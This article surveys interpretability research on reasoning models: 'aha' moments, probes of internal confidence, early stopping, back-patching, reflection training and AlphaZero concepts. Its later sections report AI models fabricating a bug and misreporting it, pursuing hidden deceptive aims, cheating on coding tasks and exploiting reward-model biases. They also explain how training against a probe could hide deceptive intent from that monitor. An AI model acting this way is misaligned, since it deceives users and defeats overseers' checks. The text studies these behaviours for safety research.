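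The same paper also uses "aha moment" for a sudden increase during training in how often the model wrote "wait" when reflecting. Over the full training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but this doesn't show that reflection caused the improvement. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the aha moment as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text, often marked by "wait" or "alternatively".

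Human-sounding phrases that announce a change of course are, on their own, a poor guide to whether a model has had an insight. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites one attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's training in which models already reflected on their answers at epoch 0, the very start. In another attempt, a model learned to correct itself without ever using such phrases.

### A definition with three conditions

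d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested whether changes of course improve answers. They trained three small models with the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had used, and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on cryptic crosswords, on mathematics and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way to free one of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics only. Each checkpoint then made eight attempts at every test problem, at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). This produced more than a million chains of thought.

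To find changes of course, the researchers searched each text for phrases such as "wait", "hold on" or "scratch that". If one appeared, GPT-4o judged whether the text also showed a substantive change of plan, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier candidate. The researchers counted texts that met both requirements as containing a shift.

Their definition of an "aha" moment is stricter. It applies to a problem at a particular checkpoint *k*, not to a single text, and has three conditions:

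1. The model failed before: P(correct) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint.
2. It rarely changed course before: P(shift) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint.
3. Changing course now helps: P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃ at checkpoint *k*.

All three thresholds default to 0.125. With eight attempts per problem, the conditions on earlier checkpoints therefore require that no attempt succeeded and none contained a shift. This excludes models that already solve the problem occasionally or habitually reconsider their work, so the definition itself makes "aha" moments rare.

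The paper prints several examples found with looser thresholds. One problem is to find the minimum of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 4/*c* + 16/*d* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive and add up to 1. In one attempt, Qwen2.5-1.5B first got infinity, wrote that this gave no finite minimum, switched to an inequality between two kinds of average, and correctly answered 64. The other seven attempts failed, so P(correct | shift) is 1, P(correct) is 0.125, and the gain is 0.875. This attempt looks much more like insight than DeepSeek's passage does.

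Another example shows how fragile the measure is. In a problem about a sum of absolute values, the correct answer is 27. The model answered −1/27, and the scoring apparently counted this as correct. When the classification depends on one success in eight, a single scoring error can create an "aha" moment.

### Rare, and mostly in wrong answers

Across the three trained models, 6.31% of texts contained a shift. The strict detector flagged only 1.79% of the texts from the three kinds of puzzle. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran the shift detector on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

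| Model | Task | Texts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
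| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower with a shift than without. Part of this gap arises because the model changes course more often on problems it tends to get wrong, and controlling for the problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. Pooling all three tasks gives an accuracy of 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, but that comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. Shifts did not become helpful later in training.

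The apparent exception for crosswords is unstable. Controlling for the problem left no reliable effect, and a second analysis in the same paper gives a gap of 6 points in the opposite direction. The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so the model wrote some of the cue words because it was instructed to.

### What the word "wait" cannot reveal

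A detector that requires a cue word misses any change of course that the text doesn't announce. As a check, human annotators read 100 texts without cue words and found no changes of course. But they too saw only the text, so they could have missed changes that it didn't show.

People also disagree about what counts as a shift. On 20 texts, the average agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority verdict was higher, at 0.79.

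The trained models also differed greatly from R1-Zero, the model that prompted the question. They had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion, and trained for at most 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400. Their output was limited to 300 to 750 tokens, depending on the task, which left little room to get stuck and start again. Training raised their mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points. If large-scale reinforcement learning does produce something like insight, these models may never have reached the stage where it appears.

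The test of DeepSeek-R1 only partly fills this gap. R1 solved about 54% of the MATH-500 problems without a shift, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3% on the same set. The prompt's limit of 750 tokens may explain the difference, since R1 normally writes much more. The paper's main discussion also reports that R1 changed course in 0–0.25% of texts, while its tables give about 5%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how R1 behaves in normal use.

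### Changes of course and internal confidence

Boppana and colleagues looked for a matching change inside the model. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each step of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU questions as backtracking, a sudden realisation, a reconsideration or none of these. They then compared the labels with their attention probe's confidence in the final answer.

Such passages made up 2.0% of steps in the texts where that confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Realisations alone accounted for 0.4% and 0.9%. This ratio of about two to one is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that these passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in internal confidence. The second group also includes any text whose confidence dipped below 90%, even if it never moved far. Its questions were probably harder, which could increase both uncertainty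 and rechecking without one causing the other.

If the passages express an internal change, they should appear at about the same time as that change. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether a labelled passage came within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. In GPT-OSS, the passages tended to come before the jumps, as if writing the reconsideration helped change the answer. The results varied substantially with the window size and threshold, so the timing remains unsettled.

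In some texts, a sudden change of course does coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. One question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the text turned to the difference between the two versions, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed together. The text here seems to record a real change in the model, though the researchers picked this example to illustrate the point.

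### Better ideas found and dropped

A change of course can also improve the reasoning without producing the right answer, or the model can make an improvement and then abandon it. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *AhaPro* using 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. A rebus represents a word or phrase through pictures, sounds or the arrangement of characters. For example, "stand" written above "I" means "I understand". Solving a rebus often depends on reinterpreting a clue, so rebuses are a more natural test of insight than school mathematics. By the same criteria, models had 0.53 "aha" moments per rebus, 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. This may be another reason why d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who used MATH-500, found so few.

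Guo and colleagues described the reasoning at each point by its candidate answers, the evidence used so far, and whether that evidence supports the candidates. They first marked possible "aha" moments, such as a reflective phrase, a failed check or a new candidate. One of these is *substantive* if it starts from an existing line of reasoning, has an identifiable trigger, revises something central and cites evidence for the revision. What happens next determines its outcome:

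| Outcome | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Functional | Finds a better state of reasoning and keeps it |
| Missed | Finds a better state but drops it |
| Unresolved | Finds nothing better and keeps its old line |
| Ineffective | Adopts a revision that is no better |
| Regressive | Adopts a revision that is worse |

"Better" means a higher average of three scores, each between 0 and 1, for the answer, the evidence and the fit between them. Suppose a model scores 0 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for evidence and 0.5 for fit, an average of 0.25. If it then finds another clue and its evidence score rises to 0.5, the average becomes 0.33. The event is functional if the model keeps the revision, even though the answer is still wrong.

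Across eleven models, between 15% and 67% of the possible "aha" moments were substantive. Models also dropped between 7.7% (GPT-5.5) and 60.2% (Doubao 2.1 Pro) of the better states they reached. Comparisons between models are rough because visible reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and over 19,000 for Kimi K3.

Even so, every model was more accurate with its final answer than with its first, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. Nearly all of these corrections came with a functional "aha", but that is close to true by definition, since a correct answer accounts for a third of the quality score.

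An experiment on two Qwen models measured separately whether a model dropped a wrong answer and whether it found the right one. Starting from points where it had noticed a conflict but still held a wrong candidate, the model continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and conflict. Removing the earlier reasoning cut how often Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong candidate from 47.7% to 9.1%, but raised how often it answered correctly only from 11.4% to 15.9%. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong candidate in 25.0% of cases, down from 56.7%, and answered correctly in 18.3%, up from 10.0%. Earlier text seems to hold the models to a bad idea, somewhat like an impasse in a person, but escaping it rarely leads to the solution.

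These criteria identify useful revisions better than reflective phrases do. On 110 texts checked by people, they scored 80.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms, against 65.3% for phrases alone. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the text whether an "aha" moment happens inside the model.

### Why useful doubts can look harmful

These papers disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked whether texts with a shift are more often correct, while Boppana and colleagues asked whether such passages reflect real uncertainty. If they do, texts with a shift should be less accurate, because models are more often wrong when unsure.

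Suppose a model makes 100 confident attempts and gets 90 right. It also makes 100 unsure attempts and reconsiders in half of them, which raises its chance of being right in those from 30% to 40%. Its accuracy is then 40% when it reconsiders and 70% when it doesn't, since it gets 105 of the other 150 attempts right (90 confident and 15 unsure). Reconsidering therefore appears to lower accuracy by 30 points, even though it raises the model's chance of being right by 10 points each time.

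d'Aliberti and Ribeiro partly addressed this by measuring uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all tokens, and the researchers averaged *H* over each text. Among the most uncertain fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics texts, the accuracy gap was 7 points, versus 23 in the rest. After further adjustments, the effect in the uncertain fifth was no longer distinguishable from zero. So there is no good evidence that spontaneous shifts help these models, but the evidence of harm is weaker than it appears from the raw figures.

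The studies conflict more directly over when shifts occur. In mathematics, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found shifts less often in texts with high entropy, while Boppana and colleagues found inflection points more often when the probe was less confident. These measures differ because entropy can be high when the next sentence could be phrased in several ways, even if the model's answer is not in doubt. The models also differed greatly in size, so it is unclear which difference matters.

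AhaPro's result is compatible with both. AhaPro compares the first and last answers within the same text, so a model can improve on a bad first answer and still do worse than on puzzles where it didn't need to revise. But this comparison cannot show that the "aha" caused the improvement, because the first answer may have been only a tentative guess.

### What would count as a leap to insight

Showing that a sudden change in the text is an insight would take three kinds of evidence, and none of these studies provides all of them for the same passages.

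An insight requires an internal change. A probe or forced answering could show the model's favoured answer switching between two nearby points, as at the commitment boundary. Researchers would need to fix the size of the jump and the time window in advance. The second probe that Han and colleagues recommend would help rule out a false signal from the next word. For a leap, the preceding text must also lack steps that lead to the new answer.

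The change also has to affect the answer. To test this, researchers could restore the relevant activations to their earlier state and let the model continue. If the old answer returns, but an equally large, unrelated disturbance leaves the new answer in place, the final answer depends on the change. Deleting the word "wait" would not test this, since the model may have changed its answer before writing that word. Asking the model to reconsider after it has finished would not test it either, because the prompt adds new input.

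Finally, the change has to make correct answers more likely. Otherwise, a detector would also pick up sudden mistakes. Becker and colleagues found that people can feel strong insight about wrong answers too. The fairest comparison starts many continuations from the same point and blocks the internal change in only some of them. If 60 of 100 are correct with the change and 40 of 100 without it, the gain cannot come from easier problems or a better start.

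## Putting located inferences to use

Researchers who know where or when a model reaches a conclusion can stop the model at that point, repeat a step that came too late, or teach the conclusion to people. A practical gain doesn't prove that they found the right place, though, because several of these procedures could help for other reasons.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

A reasoning model may go on writing for hundreds of tokens after its answer has settled, and every token takes computing time. Boppana and colleagues used their attention probe as a stopping signal. At each step, the probe assigns a probability to each of the four answer options. When the highest probability passes a threshold, the model stops writing and that option becomes the answer. The probe must be well calibrated, meaning that options it assigns a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. It was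 well calibrated on MMLU, the benchmark it was trained on, and on GPQA-Diamond.

With a threshold of 95% on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The paper's abstract reports different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, but doesn't state the thresholds. In both sets of figures, the saving is larger on MMLU, which has the easier questions.

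Much of the MMLU saving probably comes from the many questions where the probe was confident from the first step. Switching reasoning off would save those tokens too, but someone would have to know beforehand which questions are easy. With the probe, its confidence on each question determines when to stop. However, the probe can only choose among four fixed options, so it cannot answer open-ended problems.

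Scalena and colleagues avoided this limit by training a probe to recognise whether the model has settled on an answer, regardless of which one. Once the probe detects a settled answer for two sentences in a row, the procedure cuts the text there and adds a phrase that makes the model answer. The table compares this signal with the commitment boundary they had found by forced answering. They trained the probes on MATH-500, and the ranges cover three other sets of problems.

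| Model | Problems | Signal too early | No signal | Median delay, as share of text | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Others | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 16% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Others | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Others | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

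On MATH-500, Gemma's probe had the most early and missed signals but saved the most tokens, 55%. Gemma settles on its answers so early that even a late stop cuts a lot of text. Token savings therefore depend heavily on how much a model writes after settling on an answer, and are a poor measure of how well the probe works.

A signal that comes too early is worse than a late one because it can end the reasoning before the model reaches the right answer, rather than just waste tokens. With full reasoning, gpt-oss-20b solved 80% of the MATH-500 problems. Stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, or about 71% of problems solved. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every text at the same fraction of its length did worse, with accuracy falling as low as 57%.

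On the logic puzzles, accuracy dropped from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%, which is too small to justify the lost accuracy for almost any purpose. Scalena and colleagues warn against stopping early where individual answers matter a great deal, as in medicine or law. They also did not compare their probe with established methods for stopping early, so it isn't clear that reading activations is the best way to decide when to stop.

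### Repeating a step that came too late

Stopping early helps when a model has finished sooner than its text suggests, but on two-hop questions the bridge entity can appear too late in the network for the remaining layers to use it. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They ran a question and saved the activation at one position in a late layer, such as layer 20. Then they ran the question again and put the saved activation into an earlier layer, such as layer 8, at the same position. The layers in between processed the result a second time, which gave the model more depth without any new weights.

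They tried this on questions that a model had answered wrongly even though it could recall both facts, and counted a question as repaired if *any* pair of layers gave the right answer. Back-patching the subject's position repaired between 32% of questions (LLaMA 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B), and back-patching the last position repaired 36–62%.

This count errs on the high side because it can include accidental repairs. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, the search would repair 39% of questions. Real pairs are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a control would help. One possible control is to count how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as the name of another musician's spouse.

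The successful pairs follow a pattern that luck would not explain. Patching the subject's activation into high layers never worked, presumably because too few layers remained. At the last position, moving an activation from the upper layers to the lower ones worked best.

Back-patching can help diagnose a model's errors, but it isn't yet a method for answering questions. A successful patch suggests that the model had the facts but needed another pass through some layers to combine them. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to choose that patch. Someone who didn't know it would get hundreds of outputs with no way to choose between them. Biran and colleagues make the same point, and add that written reasoning would be far more effective if accuracy were the only goal. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this means only that at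 least one patch preserved each answer, and other patches may have changed it.

Yu and colleagues removed the need to choose a patch by building the idea into the model. In ordinary attention, each position collects information from vectors in the same layer. In their design, called back attention, a low layer collects information from higher layers:

*B* = softmax( (*h*low *W*Q)(*h*high *W*K)ᵀ / √*d* ) · (*h*high *W*V) *W*O

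Here *h*low and *h*high are the vectors at the low layer and the higher layers, the four *W*s are learned matrices, and *d* is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The softmax weights determine how much to take from each high-layer vector, and the rest of the formula copies the weighted mixture. The model first runs normally to produce *h*high, then adds *B* at the low layer and runs again from there.

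In a small test on addition, a one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. The back-attention model used 56.7% as many weights as the two-layer model but ran its single layer twice, so it saved weights rather than computation.

Yu and colleagues then trained back attention at layer 6 of five existing models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 4–12% to 35–48%. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained module mainly copied information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last position. This fits their earlier diagnosis that the model extracts the mother's name, Maria, too late.

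These gains probably overstate the benefit of the backward link, because the module was trained for the task and the models it was compared with were not. Llama 3's score on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 21.1% to 88.9%, and some of that gain may come from learning what kind of answer the test required. A fairer comparison would be with an equally large trained module that has no access to higher layers.

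According to Yu and colleagues, the second run raises the computation per token to about 1.8 times the usual amount. A two-token answer would then take as much computation as 3.6 ordinary tokens, still much less than a page of written reasoning.

### Prompting a model to reconsider

Spontaneous changes of course did not reliably help the models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied, so the researchers also tested prompting the change externally. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each problem normally, then queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

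On MATH-500, accuracy rose 8.41 percentage points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. It rose 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 points on Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The paper's introduction attributes the MATH-500 gain to triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain, but the figure comes from adding the cue to every problem.

The cue also turned some right answers wrong. Of 320,000 paired attempts on MATH-500, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The model started with about 217,000 wrong answers and 103,000 right ones, so the cue changed about 23% of each. Accuracy rose because there were more wrong answers to correct. At those rates, a model that already solved more than about half of the problems would lose accuracy.

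This is a good reason to prompt only when the model is likely to be wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used the entropy of the first attempt as a signal and report larger gains among the most uncertain fifth of attempts. Entropy depends only on the next-token probabilities, so this trigger doesn't require reading the model's activations. An answer probe's confidence could serve as the trigger instead, but they did not test this. Their main comparison is with the first attempt alone. A second attempt with a neutral phrase would show how much of the gain depends on the request to reconsider.

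### Changing unspoken reasoning through training

Anthropic's work on the J-space suggested a less direct way to use located inferences. If a model's unwritten reasoning uses representations of words it might say later, training what it would say if interrupted should also change its behavior when nobody interrupts. The researchers tested this prediction with *counterfactual reflection training* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

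They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, cut each one off at a random point, and added a question prompting the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the target reflections, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, not on the work before them.

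During testing, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model wrote a progress report, which another language model scored from 0 (the model admitted the fabrication) to 1 (it presented the bug as real). The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The other test used 100 role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. On a similar scale, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the aim.

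After training, J-lens readings of the test prompts contained more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model had written anything. The researchers deleted the lens directions for these words to see whether the improvement depended on them.

| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words deleted | After training, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
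| Hidden deceptive aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the deletion shrank the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on these directions. On the hidden aims, the deletion made both models more deceptive but shrank the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit of training remained. The method worked on both tests, but the proposed explanation accounts well only for the result on the planted bugs.

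Training on any text about honesty might also make a model more honest. Researchers could test whether the placement of the reflections matters by training another copy of the model on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In all these cases, people use a located conclusion to change how a model works. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach such conclusions to people instead. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves to guide a search through possible continuations.

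They looked for the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans by comparing the continuation it chose with worse ones that it had considered. If an idea explains the choice, some direction in the network's activations should register more strongly along the chosen continuation. They searched for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *h*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *h*⁻(*t*) at every move *t*

where *h*⁺ is an activation from the chosen continuation and *h*⁻ one from a worse continuation. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they wanted the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero and leave a simpler concept. (As written, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so a usable version needs a margin.) Some plans work by preventing something, and for those they reversed the inequality.

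To find advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. This gave many candidates, which then had to pass two tests:

1. **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
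2. **Is it new to people?** They collected the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero set. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

Schut and colleagues also checked whether the network uses such directions. When they strengthened the vector for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. They report this check for known themes, so there is less evidence that the network uses the new concepts.

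Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
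| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen in a later variation. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to e3, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. That player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On a different concept, another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

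Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 after. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the natural move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by also training it on random AlphaZero positions, which helped much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Some of the grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles but chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores reflect.

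In the *PNAS* version of the study, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the experiment with the grandmasters preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept. They place the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding", which seems about right, because provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, but AlphaZero combined it with other plans in a new way.

Chess is an unusually easy place to try this, because a strong program can check whether a move is good. In science, a conclusion found inside a network would need its own experiment to test it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, showed that the J-lens can reveal Claude Sonnet 4.5 identifying a protein's biological function from its raw sequence. This would be a discovery only if nobody already knew the function and a laboratory test confirmed it.

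### When a reading becomes a training target

Developers could also use readings to screen models for hidden aims. Anthropic's researchers tried this with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. They asked it for ordinary programs, such as one that checks credit card numbers, and applied the J-lens at the start of its reply. The readings contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", although the request gave no reason for them. A comparison model without this training showed almost none of these words. The researchers also tested the model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readings even on unrelated questions, but the logit lens found neither word.

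It would be tempting to go one step further and penalise a model during training whenever such words appear. The danger is that training could remove the words from the reading and leave the aim in place. Suppose a probe measures deceptive intent as

score = 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*

where *x* is the strength of the intent and *y* is something harmless that the probe happens to pick up. A model with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 scores 0.8. Training could bring the score to zero by reducing *x* to 0, which is what the developers want. It could also leave *x* at 1 and move *y* to −1.33. The penalty is the same in both cases, and the probe can no longer tell an honest model from a deceptive one.

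None of the experiments in this section trained a model against a reading, so the evidence on how often this would happen is indirect. Models can clearly use information that the J-lens doesn't show. Claude kept track of line length without any numbers appearing in the lens, and swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space changed some answers. A model trained to keep "fraud" out of its readings might therefore represent the same intent outside the J-space.

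The cheating model also went through safety training, which rewarded good behaviour and did not use the lens. The suspicious words became less frequent but did not disappear, and the model still misbehaved on some coding tasks. The lens readings and the behaviour changed in the same direction, as they should if the lens was still tracking the problem. This doesn't show what would have happened if the training had based its reward on the lens readings.

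Counterfactual reflection training avoids the problem because it trains only on text. The researchers used the lens afterwards, as a separate check. If they had trained the model directly to strengthen the direction for "honest", finding that word in the lens would have proved very little.

Using a probe only to decide when to stop the model early also leaves its weights unchanged, so it doesn't train the model to trigger the probe. If developers rewarded the model for triggering the probe sooner, it could learn to produce the signal before it had worked out the answer.

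A direct test would train one copy of a model against a reading and another on behaviour alone. Researchers would then compare how the two copies behave in new situations and check whether a newly trained probe finds the concept that the old one no longer detects. In practice, keeping some readings out of training and using them only as checks would also be a safeguard. It would be weaker if developers repeatedly discarded models that failed the check, since the remaining models may include some with problems that the reading misses.
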